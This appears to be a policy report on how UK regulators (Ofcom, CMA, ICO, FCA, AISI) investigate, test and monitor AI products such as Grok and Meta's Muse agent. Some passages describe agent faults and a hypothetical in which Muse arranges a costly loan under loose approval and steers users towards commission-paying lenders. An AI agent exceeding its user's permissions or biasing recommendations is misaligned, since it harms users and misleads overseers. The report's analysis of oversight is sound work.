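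The investigation also found that, in certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X has since changed its service, and Ofcom has dropped this part of the case but is still monitoring the age checks. On 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content and complaints. If it thinks X did not, it will issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond. It could then fine X up to £18m or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

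### Chatbots outside the Act

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces.

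Suppose a man asks Grok for an intimate picture of a colleague. If he asks on X and the picture appears in a post, X has duties under the Act because other users can see it. If he makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and keeps it on his phone, the Act generally does not apply. The exception is pornography, where the provider must use age checks to keep children from seeing it, but this does not protect the colleague. Since 6 February, requesting such a picture without her consent has also been a crime, which is enforced by the police, not Ofcom.

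Ofcom therefore could not investigate X.AI over illegal images made in the standalone app, but it asked the company about the risks. X.AI, now called SpaceXAI, then blocked people from using the app to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. It later restricted pornographic images for people in the UK and stopped its "companion" chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom negotiated these changes, some of which it had no power to require. It is less clear what Ofcom could do if SpaceXAI lifted the restriction on images of real people.

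The law has changed since January, but not enough to close the gap by itself. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent in April, extends the law to the excluded chatbots only if ministers make regulations. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that represents Meta in a case against Ofcom, expected these regulations by the end of the year. In mid-October Ofcom was still discussing with SpaceXAI how the Act applied to the standalone service.

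### What Ofcom can demand

For services that the Act does cover, Ofcom has a wide choice of powers.

| Power | What Ofcom can require | A practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice (section 100) | Existing records, or new data that the company has to obtain or generate | Ofcom has to know what to ask for |
| Remote viewing (section 100) | A live view of algorithms and other systems at work, or of the results of a test that Ofcom has required | Applies to fewer kinds of company, with at least seven days' notice |
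| Skilled person's report (section 104) | A report by an outside expert, at the provider's expense | The expert answers the questions that Ofcom sets |
| Entry, inspection and audit (section 107 and Schedule 12) | Access to business premises, documents and equipment, and explanations from staff | Awkward if the engineers and computers are abroad |

The power to make a company generate information is especially useful for AI, because the most interesting figures often don't exist yet. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) notes that a company cannot refuse on the ground that it has never measured something. Ofcom could ask a social network how often its image generator refuses requests to undress people, and the company would have to start counting if it hadn't already.

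Ofcom can also send an information notice to anyone it believes has the information or could obtain it. Ofcom has no safety powers over the underlying models, as Breeze told MPs, so it cannot order a developer to retrain a model just because a social network uses it. But it could demand test results from that developer if it needed them to judge whether the social network was complying with the Act.

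Under section 104, Ofcom can appoint the skilled person itself or tell the provider to appoint one. The provider and its staff must give the expert reasonable help. An engineer appointed this way could examine an image filter in far more detail than a regulator's general staff could. Ofcom must also obtain a skilled person's report before it can order a service to use particular technology to detect child abuse or terrorist content.

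The powers in Schedule 12 are closer to a traditional inspection. Ofcom's authorised staff can visit a provider's business premises on notice, or get a warrant in more serious cases. They can also carry out an audit, in which the provider has to show them its documents and equipment and explain how things work. However, X's European company is in Dublin, where a British warrant is not much use.

A company that ignores an information notice risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager, who can be prosecuted if the company commits an offence such as giving false information and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests, one of them for its risk assessment.

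Making foreign companies pay is harder. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling over £7m on 11 providers, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Only two of the providers had paid, and they had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Most of the early fines were on small foreign services, and Griffiths expected large companies to be more likely to pay because they usually have assets in the UK.

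He also suggested a new power for Ofcom to make a service take temporary action in urgent cases. At present Ofcom has to go to court, and needs almost as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. During the Grok affair, this power might have mattered more than another way of gathering evidence, since anyone could see what was happening but Ofcom could not order X to switch the feature off that week.

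### The High Court's ruling on information notices

Large companies have British assets, but they also have the lawyers to contest Ofcom's demands. In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. The companies challenged the notices in court. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said compliance would cost millions of pounds.

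On 30 October the High Court rejected the challenge. It held that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and that judges will ask only whether the decision was rational. But judges decide for themselves whether a notice is proportionate, meaning that the use Ofcom will make of the information justifies the burden. A company has to prove how much work the notice adds to what the Act already requires, and Meta, TikTok and X had given only general evidence about cost. The court added that a service's size does not by itself show that a notice is too burdensome, because size is part of what creates the risk.

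The case was about content moderation figures, but the same reasoning would probably apply if Ofcom ordered a company to test an AI system. A company that wanted to resist would need to show how much staff time and computing the test would take. The court did not decide how to treat the combined burden of repeated requests. This could matter if Ofcom wanted the same test every month, since a permanent programme may be harder to justify than a single test.

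### Whether Ofcom has used its testing powers

Ofcom routinely sends information notices, but it has been much slower to use remote viewing. In May Ofcom (2026) said it was "exploring" remote inspections and audits by skilled experts to check what social media companies had told it about their recommendation algorithms, moderation and age checks. Linklaters noted that Ofcom had previously reserved these powers for the most serious cases. In July Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was protecting children from harmful content. The notice refers to its "formal powers" to gather evidence, but these may not include inspections.

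Ofcom does not appear to have announced a remote inspection or compulsory test of an AI model. It may have used these powers without announcing it, because the law restricts what it can publish about companies. But its account of the X investigation describes other evidence in detail, and a live test of Grok would have been an obvious thing to mention.

Ofcom can achieve quite a lot without them. Its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* describes comparing a risk assessment from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, with other evidence and concluding that the assessment did not accurately represent the risks. Ofcom also plans to compare the results of its own tests with X's figures on how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. Checking a company's account against independent evidence is a sensible way to use limited staff, and it gives Ofcom some idea of when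 a more intrusive inspection would be worthwhile.

### The CMA's power to require a demonstration or test

The CMA has a comparable power under section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act gives it special oversight of firms with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity. The CMA can make such a firm perform a specified demonstration or test, or vary its usual conduct to produce information.

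This allows experiments. Suppose publishers complain that AI summaries at the top of Google's search results are taking away their readers. The CMA could order Google to hide the summaries from a random 1% of British users for two weeks and compare how often they and other users click through to news sites. Because Google would choose the users at random, the difference would show the effect of the summaries, which Google's internal correspondence could not. A similar experiment by Ofcom might reveal whether a warning message puts people off asking Grok for illegal images, but the Online Safety Act is less explicit about changing a service's conduct for this purpose.

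The CMA's power is narrower. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including its AI summaries but not the Gemini assistant. Later that month it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. It did not designate OpenAI or Anthropic. The CMA also has to use the power for its work on digital markets, so it could not order a safety test of Gemini unrelated to that work. It does not appear to have announced any test of an AI model under section 69.

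### What a test order would have to specify

Either regulator would have to give a company more specific instructions than "test whether Grok is safe". Suppose Ofcom wanted to know how well X's new restrictions worked, and recruited adult volunteers who agreed to the use of their photographs. It would first have to choose which Grok to test, since the account on X, the standalone app and the version for software developers may have different filters. It would also have to specify whether the tester has a free or paid account, whether to make requests only in English, and what counts as a failure. X might count only nudity, but a woman whose photograph was edited to show her in transparent underwear would reasonably count that too.

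The results would also need careful interpretation, because people can try again after a refusal. If Grok refused 980 of 1,000 test requests, and each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of getting a picture. A test that sends each request once would not measure this risk. The true figure could be higher, because real attempts are not independent: users learn from refusals and share wording that works.

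Ofcom must also give seven days' notice, so X could fix a weakness before Ofcom's staff started watching. That would be good for users, but Ofcom would learn little about how the system had behaved in the previous month. To find out, it would need to combine the live test with X's logs and a record of changes to the software.

Ofcom's AI specialists could probably design a test like this, and could use a skilled person's report if they needed outside help. A regulator without such staff would get less from the same powers. It might accept the company's own definition of failure, or demand huge amounts of data and not read it.

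Ofcom's main problem in January was that it lacked legal authority over the standalone Grok app and a quick way to order changes on X. Expertise mattered less, because journalists and charities had already found the images and it took no statistical skill to see that Grok should not be producing them. Expertise matters more once a company has introduced safeguards, because somebody then has to judge whether a low failure rate is low enough and whether the test would have found the failures that users find.

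### Legal testing for child abuse images

Legal risk ruled out some tests even for people who knew how to run them. The most direct way to check whether an image model can produce child abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the model complies, the tester may have committed a crime. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. Possession is a separate offence. There is a defence for people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a developer checking its own product could not be confident that a court would accept it.

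Testers therefore had to use indirect methods, such as checking separately whether a model could produce adult pornography and whether it could produce realistic pictures of children in ordinary scenes. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, or a filter may block the combination. Indirect tests cannot show which. A developer could therefore release a model without knowing whether its most important safeguard worked, even though an offender could quickly find out by breaking the law.

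In November 2025 the government announced a change to the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers designate AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the IWF, as authorised testers. These testers could check a model's safeguards against child abuse images without risking prosecution, and test for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government promised to bring together experts to design rules for testing safely.

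The Bill became law in April 2026, but a developer or charity still needs authorisation from ministers before it can start testing, and it is unclear whether ministers have authorised anyone yet. Testing without authorisation carries much the same legal risk as before. The Act also makes it an offence to make or adapt an AI tool to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Authorisation is therefore particularly important for testers who want to fine-tune a model, as AISI does for other dangers, because the altered model might itself count as an illegal tool.

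The scheme permits tests but does not require developers to allow them. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the scheme in November 2025 and asked the government to make testing compulsory. An authorised charity could still download and test an open image model without the developer's help. To test a closed model, it would normally need at least an account, and probably the company's agreement not to ban it for making requests that the company's filters are designed to block.

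Authorised testers also need people who can interpret the results. The person in a generated picture has no real age, so somebody has to judge whether they look like a child, and reviewers may disagree about teenagers. The IWF's analysts have experience of making these judgements. They also have secure storage and psychological support, which any new tester would have to provide before generating any images. Ofcom could use the charity's findings to decide what to ask a regulated service, but the testing scheme does not by itself give those findings legal force against a developer.

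## Meta's Muse agent and voluntary monitoring

Ofcom can order a company to run a test on a particular day, but the company may change the product the following week. In November 2026 Meta agreed to let the ICO follow the development of Muse, a personal AI agent that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. The agreement is the closest thing the UK has to a regulator's ongoing oversight of an AI product with the developer's consent, but the ICO has published only one sentence about how the agreement works.

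### What Muse does

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, for adults only. It had launched in the United States in September, and people had since downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*. Users can connect Muse to their email, calendar and shopping accounts, then ask it to chase a refund or renew their car insurance. Meta has agreements with companies such as Marks & Spencer, Currys and easyJet. If a company has no app that connects to Muse, the agent uses the company's website, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

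Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes the agent's controls. Muse has to get the user's approval for every purchase, but users can let it do some other things without asking each time. A separate "security agent" compares Muse's actions with the permissions the user has granted. Muse also keeps a full record of what it has done, what it plans to do next and what the user has approved. Users can see this record, and it is the obvious place for a regulator to start.

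The controls have not always worked. In the week before the UK launch, Reuters reported that Meta staff had complained about Muse. It had reminded one employee to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had sent a message containing random bank balances. The Paypers understood that most of the reported problems came from a bug that no longer exists. Security researchers had found many other flaws, according to TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*. Only Meta could count the users these faults affected.

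### Why a check before launch is not enough

Muse has already changed since its American launch. The Italian site Punto Informatico reports in *Meta Muse arriva nel Regno Unito, ma le autorità vigilano* that Meta added voice conversations with personalised avatars in early November and planned to connect PayPal within weeks of the UK launch. Even a regulator that tested Muse thoroughly on launch day could not have seen how it handles a PayPal account.

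Users also change Muse by connecting accounts and adjusting permissions. Punto Informatico lists sixteen launch partners. If a user can give Muse no access, read-only access or permission to act for each partner, there are about 43 million combinations, and adding PayPal would triple that number. Most would behave alike, so testers could try a sample, but they would need a new sample after every major update.

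An update can also change which laws apply, even if the product's general purpose stays the same. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) lists three kinds of change that could do this: access to new data, the ability to take a new action, and less human oversight. If Meta removed one confirmation screen, for example, Muse would still help with shopping, but the user might no longer have agreed to what it bought.

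The DRCF's members had discussed this problem before Muse existed in the UK. In March they published the DRCF discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI*, which does not set policy. One of the accompanying conclusions, as summarised by the law firm Wiggin, is that companies could release new abilities gradually so that somebody can monitor them in real time. A sudden rise in complaints would then be easier to trace to a particular change, but somebody outside the company would need to know when each change happened.

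### What the regulators did before the launch

On 30 October, in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom explained how existing law applies to personal agents. They warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They also wanted businesses to consider how to disclose any commercial interest behind an agent's recommendations, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

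Consumers seem to share some of these worries. Lewis Silkin cite a survey from a later DRCF report in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Some people who responded to the DRCF asked for traceable logs of what agents do.

The four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the AI minister on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). They said that some firms had been constructive but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The quoted sentence does not name a company, so it is not evidence that Meta had been evasive. It does suggest that some firms had talked to one regulator and neglected another, which is a particular problem with agents because a single product can involve all four regulators.

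The regulators also asked firms to check later changes to their products against the law, and wanted banks and telecoms companies to contact them early if they were considering deals with agent providers. But these were only expectations. A company can generally launch an agent in the UK without telling any of the four regulators, unless it needs FCA authorisation or has to consult the ICO about high-risk processing.

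Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before launch. On launch day, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had changed its terms and conditions after their talks to make them fairer to consumers. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) pointed out that the CMA did not identify the changed clauses, publish a comparison with the old terms or formally approve Muse. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the changes removed a serious unfairness or tidied up wording.

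The CMA promised to review how Muse works in practice. It can now decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, order refunds and impose a fine of up to 10% of global turnover, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *The Price Customers See Upfront Should Be The Price They Pay* (2026). The CMA and the other DRCF members have also set up an online form for people to describe their experiences with agents, which could bring in complaints that Meta would not have passed on.

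The FCA published its expectations the same day in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which did not name Meta. The FCA warned that some agents would need authorisation at launch and that others would come to need it, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). A company cannot avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, because the legal test is what the agent does.

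The FCA accepted that the personal context behind an AI system's answers can complicate the legal questions. "Fixed-rate mortgages protect you from rising interest rates" is general information, but it starts to sound like a personal recommendation when an agent says it after reading your payslips and mortgage statement. Meta may already face a similar question, since arranging insurance can be a regulated activity and Meta advertises Muse as a way to renew a car policy. Whether Meta needs authorisation would depend on how much of the choosing and arranging Muse does.

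### What Meta agreed with the ICO

In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that Meta had committed to "a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme" so that the ICO could "scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as it is developing". Meta did not mention the scheme in its own launch announcement, saying only that it had engaged constructively with the authorities.

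Neither organisation appears to have published the terms. Arnold named three subjects but did not say what Meta must report about each, or how often. It is also unclear whether the ICO will receive data or only Meta's descriptions, how long the scheme will last, and whether the ICO will publish what it learns.

The underlying data could show regulators much more than Meta's description of it. Suppose Muse takes 10 million actions a week in the UK, and one in every 100,000 goes beyond the user's permissions. Meta could truthfully report that more than 99.99% of actions were authorised. With the data, ICO staff could see the 100 unauthorised actions each week and check whether they were trivial, such as opening the wrong calendar, or serious, such as sending people's medical letters to strangers. They could also check whether the number rose after an update.

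The ICO has not published any consequence for Meta if it stops reporting. Since the scheme is voluntary, Meta could probably leave without being penalised for it. The ICO could still use its information notices and audit powers, which gives Meta a good reason to continue. A gradual decline in reporting would be harder to deal with than an open refusal. If the reports became shorter and less informative over a year, the ICO would have to decide when to intervene, and nobody outside would know it faced that decision.

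The CMA has made firmer arrangements with large technology companies. Apple and Google offered it commitments on their mobile platforms in February 2026. These are not formal legal requirements, but the CMA can impose such requirements if the companies fail to comply, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action* (2026) by the law firm Kennedys. Meta itself accepted closer monitoring when it promised the CMA that it would not use advertisers' data to develop competing products. That deal provided for a monitoring trustee to report on compliance and any failures.

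Voluntary arrangements with Meta can still have some effect. In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train AI on UK users' Facebook and Instagram posts at the ICO's request. It then made objecting easier, gave users longer to do so, and resumed its plans while the ICO monitored them (ICO, 2024).

Vague terms are also understandable at this stage, because it is difficult to specify what a company must report before anyone knows which measurements matter. The ICO had closed its call for evidence on agents only the week before the launch, and does not expect to publish guidance until spring 2027. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledged that agents raise new legal questions, including about data permissions that keep changing. Vague terms will be harder to justify once the guidance is out.

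### An example: an update that arranges credit

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks, and she asks Muse to find a new one for under £30 a month. When she installed Muse, it could compare prices and buy a machine with her approval. After an update, it can also look for a loan. It reads her recent payslips in her email, picks a lender, fills in the application and asks her to confirm. She taps "yes" while making dinner, and finds out later that she will pay £900 over three years for a £500 machine.

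At £25 a month, the loan is within her limit, and Muse has arguably done what she asked. But Meta may now be acting as a credit broker, which usually requires FCA authorisation. It is also unclear whether a user would have to approve the loan application. Meta promises that users will approve every purchase, but a loan application is not quite a purchase, and a user might have allowed Muse to submit forms without asking.

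| Regulator | What it would need to find out | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Whether Muse recommended the loan or introduced her to the lender, and whether Meta earned commission | Her instruction; the loans Muse found and how it ranked them; the application; Meta's contract with the lender |
| ICO | Which personal data Muse used and shared, and with what permission | The emails and accounts it opened; the permissions at that moment; the data it sent to the lender |
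| CMA | Whether Meta had described the feature fairly and made the total cost clear | The screens she saw; the wording of the approval request; the terms in force that day |
| Ofcom | Probably nothing, unless the lender was a fraud that Muse had found through a post on a service such as Facebook | The post or link that led Muse to the lender |

They would also need to know which version of Muse she was using and when Meta released it. Without this, the FCA could not tell whether the loan was an isolated mistake or the first of several thousand.

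Some of the answers to these questions would be in the record Muse keeps for its users. It covers actions, plans and permissions, so it should include the application and her approval. Meta does not mention recording the loans Muse considered and rejected, or every email it read. Users can also reset Muse and delete all their Muse data. Somebody who did this in annoyance at the cost of the loan might delete the best evidence for her complaint, unless Meta had kept a copy.

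Even a complete record of her case would not show whether Muse was steering people towards expensive loans. Suppose the lender that pays Meta commission is the cheapest choice for 30% of borrowers, but Muse recommends it to 60%. Each recommendation might look defensible by itself, perhaps because that lender approves applications faster. The FCA would notice the pattern only by comparing recommendations across many users, and would then have to ask Meta whether speed or commission explained it.

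The FCA could also demand the lender's records, but the lender might not know an agent was involved. If Muse had filled in the form on the lender's website, the application could look just like one the woman had typed herself. The Mills Review considered giving each agent a verifiable identity, so that firms can tell who is acting and with whose authority, but the UK does not yet define such an identity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For now, the FCA expects firms to work out for themselves how to recognise an agent and check what its user has allowed, as The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports.

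Lenders may soon have to report some of these problems. In October the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If a fault made Muse apply for the same loan ten times for thousands of customers, and a lender caught the duplicates before paying out, that might well count as a near-miss. The lender could tell the FCA how many applications had arrived, but would probably not know why. Meta could find out from its logs, but as a technology company without FCA authorisation it would not normally have to report the fault.

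## Monitoring and testing tools that UK public bodies already run

Regulators can sometimes find faults themselves, without waiting for a company to report them. The CMA has AI software that searches online shops for unfair pricing, and the ICO has tested the advertising cookies on the 1,000 most popular websites in the UK. AISI gives away the software it developed for testing models. But most of the regulators' own tools use AI to supervise ordinary businesses, and few examine AI systems.

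### What the CMA, FCA and Ofcom have built

In the year to June 2026, the four DRCF regulators held six sessions to compare how they were using generative AI. The DRCF (2026) summarised the sessions in *Innovating With Generative AI in the DRCF Member Regulators*.

The CMA has the most ambitious tool, an AI agent that goes through a purchase as a customer would and records what it sees. It looks for drip pricing, among other things, where a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges later. If a £40 ticket costs £47 at the checkout, a record of each page will show where the extra £7 appeared. The DRCF says this work allowed the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others. Those are good results for a new tool, but the DRCF did not publish how many sites the agent had visited or how often it raised a false alarm, so it is hard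 to tell whether the agent catches most offenders or only the obvious ones.

The FCA tried something similar in a short pilot to look for "sludge", which is design that obstructs customers, such as making them phone to cancel a subscription they started with one click. People normally check for sludge by clicking through a website. In the pilot, large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, played different kinds of customer and completed many of these checks quickly. But they sometimes misread web pages, and they needed carefully written instructions to give consistent results. The FCA concluded that people still had to review the findings.

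Ofcom carries out "behavioural audits" of online services. Its staff look at how people sign up, which features affect how long they stay, how they can signal that they dislike something, and how they report a problem. The DRCF does not say whether Ofcom uses AI in these audits.

Other tools help regulators with administration. The ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation* describes software that uses a language model to read incoming emails and open a case for each, passing any it cannot handle to staff. The ICO also has a chatbot that helps organisations pay their data protection fee. An outside company, ICS.AI, built and maintains it, according to the ICO's *Chatbot*.

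### How the regulators evaluate their own AI

Regulators may test the AI systems they use themselves more systematically than any others. Several DRCF members have developed basic evaluation frameworks to decide whether a tool is good enough for a particular job.

One unnamed DRCF member has a system that searches approved internal documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model before it answers. To evaluate a tool like this, staff write test questions, collect the documents that contain the answers, and write a reference answer to each question. They decide in advance what to mark, such as accuracy, substance and whether the citations follow the house style. They then compare the tool's answers with the reference answers, and the tool passes if it scores above a set threshold. The comparison should expose hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the documents.

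Staff who have done this already have some of the skills needed to test a public chatbot. They have also learned to refine instructions on one group of documents and then try them on another, because instructions that work well on the first group may fail on new documents.

The regulators found that writing the questions and reference answers takes a long time, and that the frameworks work best when the requirements are easy to describe. Checking whether an answer cites the right paragraph of a policy is easy, but judging whether an assistant gave a worried saver a good enough answer is much harder, and two FCA officials might well disagree.

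The pass mark would also have to change. An official can check a doubtful summary against the original document, but a member of the public may simply act on the answer. An error rate that is tolerable in an internal search tool could therefore be far too high in a chatbot that gives the public pension advice.

### The ICO's cookie checks

The ICO's work on cookies is the best documented example of a UK regulator checking technology on a large scale. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some are essential, such as those that remember what is in a shopping basket. Advertising cookies help companies follow people from site to site, and the law requires the visitor's consent for them.

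The project began with the 100 most visited sites, on which the ICO used no scanning software, according to its reply to a question in March 2024 (ICO, 2024). By January it had written to 53 of them to warn them about their advertising cookies. The ICO (2024) said that month that it was developing an AI tool to find unlawful cookie banners and would hold a hackathon, an event at which programmers build prototypes quickly. In February the commissioner, John Edwards, warned a privacy conference that "our bots are coming for your bots", according to LexisNexis' *UK ICO to enforce cookie-banner compliance* (2024).

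The ICO then expanded the project. By January 2025 it had assessed 200 sites and raised concerns with 134 of them (ICO, 2025). Its *Online tracking strategy* promised to cover 1,000 sites and to introduce "automated monitoring of website compliance". The ICO does not appear to have described the software publicly or said how many of the later tests the software carried out, so it is unclear how much of the work is automatic.

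The ICO (2025) says it checks whether a site stores advertising cookies before the visitor can choose, whether rejecting them is as easy as accepting them, and whether the site stores any without consent.

A fairly simple program could do most of this. It would open the site in a clean browser and list the cookies before clicking anything, then click "reject" and list them again. It could also count the clicks needed to accept and to reject. AI would help with banners where the reject button says "Continue without agreeing" or is hidden behind "Manage settings". The program would also need a list of known advertising cookies, so that it did not report a shopping-basket cookie as a breach.

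The ICO can run these tests without a website's permission, an account, the site's source code or an information notice, because the site sends its cookies to every visitor's browser, including the regulator's. A site could block automated visitors or treat them differently from people, but staff could then visit it themselves and compare the results.

In December 2025 the ICO reported that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test. Of these, 415 had passed without any intervention. Another 585 had failed at first, and 564 of them (96%) passed after the ICO contacted them. The ICO started with letters and opened investigations when the letters had no effect. It had to issue a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that it intends to order a change, in only 17 cases. By April, 992 sites were passing, according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026).

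Testing was only part of the reason for the improvement. Site operators knew that the ICO could take action against them, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raises the maximum fine for breaking the cookie rules to match the UK GDPR's, as Mondaq's *ICO Cookie Crackdown 2.0* explains. The ICO also worked with the cookie banner suppliers that serve nearly 80% of the 500 most popular sites. Two of them, OneTrust and Usercentrics, produced UK templates that follow the ICO's guidance. Changing a supplier's template can fix hundreds of websites at once. A regulator might get a similar benefit from persuading a model developer to fix a fault, since many companies build products on the same model.

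The 99% pass rate shows only that those sites passed three checks on the day of their latest test, and the ICO has warned that sites might return to their old practices if they think nobody is looking. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* reports much worse results from a study by ALT Agency, which found problems at every telecoms firm and 90% of the news and publishing sites in its report. The two results may be compatible, because ALT Agency may have tested different sites or applied a stricter standard.

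Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the ICO refused in March to release its list of the 1,000 sites, according to the ICO's *IC-479478-B9S0* (2026). There may be a good reason for secrecy, since a published list would tell the owners of other sites that nobody was checking them. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from repeating the tests on the same sites. The ICO plans to publish a review of the project's effects later in 2026.

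### What the tools cost

Neither the DRCF nor the ICO appears to have published what these tools cost or how many staff run them. The ICO's *March 2026 management accounts* (2026) show that the whole organisation spent £106.4m in 2025/26, about six times the EHRC's budget. A tool that the ICO can easily afford might therefore be a serious expense for a smaller regulator, which has no published figure to plan from.

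Regulators are also generally not obliged to explain how their tools work. The government has a standard form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Central government departments must complete it, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to do so. The ICO has completed the form for its fee chatbot and its email software, which makes it odder that so little is public about the cookie software.

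### How Inspect works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Inspect* is a free framework for building and running tests of language models. AISI released it in May 2024 under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and adapt it. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reports that Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped it would become "a building block for AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia". OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) also includes governments and model developers among the intended users.

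Suppose the FCA wanted to use Inspect to find out how an assistant answers people like the 58-year-old who lost her pension. Its staff would start by defining a task, which is mostly a list of questions, each with a description, called the target, of what the answer should contain. One question might be "I'm 58 and want to move my whole pension into one technology fund. How do I do it?" The target might require the assistant to explain the risk of relying on a single investment before giving any instructions.

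They would then choose a "solver", the part of the program that puts the questions to the model. The simplest solver sends each question and collects the reply. Staff can also combine solvers, for example to give the model context before a question or to hold a longer conversation.

The tester connects a model mostly by naming it in the command that starts the test. The UK AI Security Institute's guide uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as an example. The FCA could give the same questions to another company's model by changing the name, though it would normally need an account with each developer and need to pay for the answers.

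Inspect can also give a model tools, which the FCA would need for testing an agent. In one of AISI's examples, the model has to solve a "capture the flag" security puzzle by searching a computer for hidden text. The FCA might instead give an agent an imitation bank account and see whether it moves money without permission.

Next, a scorer marks the answers. If the FCA asked 200 questions five times each, marking all 1,000 answers by hand at three minutes an answer would take 50 hours. Inspect can use a second AI model to compare each answer with the target. This is much faster, but the second model also makes mistakes, so staff should mark a sample by hand and check how often their marks match the model's.

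Inspect saves the results in a log that staff can open in a viewer. The log is particularly important to a regulator such as the FCA, which could not build a case on a score alone. Its lawyers would want to read the exact question and answer.

None of this requires a large laboratory. *AI Safety Institute's Inspect hello world example* reports that a newcomer to evaluations found Inspect easy to use, though only on an introductory exercise. Testers can also borrow from *Inspect Evals*, a collection of ready-made tests maintained by Generality Labs, a London non-profit. AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute contributed to the collection. A regulator could adapt the published code and keep its own pension questions secret.

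Inspect is free to download, but somebody has to keep it up to date. The UK AI Security Institute's published list of fixes includes one for a fault that could leave agents' commands out of the transcript, and another for a connection that failed with newer versions of OpenAI's software. A regulator that never updated Inspect could end up with incomplete evidence or a test that no longer ran. A regulator would also need to record which version it used for each test, in case a company later disputed the result.

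### Adapting the tools to chatbots and agents

Between them, these public bodies already have many of the parts they would need to test a chatbot from the outside.

| Existing tool or method | What a regulator could reuse | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| CMA's shopping agent | Software that uses a website as a customer would and records each page | Accounts with AI companies, and repeated conversations |
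| ICO's cookie checks | Regular retests, and letters backed by the threat of enforcement | A definition of a bad answer that staff can apply consistently |
| Ofcom's behavioural audits | Checks on how people sign up and report problems | Tests of what the chatbot tells different kinds of user |
| Internal evaluation frameworks | Experience of writing test questions, reference answers and pass marks | Questions in the public's own words, and attempts to get around safeguards |
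| Inspect | Software to run a test, score it and keep a log | A connection to the finished product, and questions about British law and services |

Inspect usually tests a model through the service that developers sell to programmers, but the same model may behave differently in a phone app. To test the finished product, a regulator could use something like the CMA's agent to type questions into the app or website, and Inspect to score the replies. However, an AI company's terms may forbid automated use, and the company could close the regulator's account. The ICO did not have this problem with cookies, because its testers were ordinary visitors who had not signed up to anything.

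Chatbots are also less predictable than cookie banners. Checking twice whether a website stores an advertising cookie before the visitor has made a choice will usually give the same result, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question well four times and badly the fifth.

An overall score can hide this pattern. Suppose the assistant in the FCA's test gives 970 good answers out of 1,000, which is above a pass mark of 95%. The 30 bad answers might be spread across 30 questions that it usually answers well. Or they might all come from six questions that it gets wrong every time, perhaps because the customer in each one has already made up their mind. The second fault would be easier for the developer to find and fix, but until it was fixed, everyone who asked one of those questions would get bad advice.

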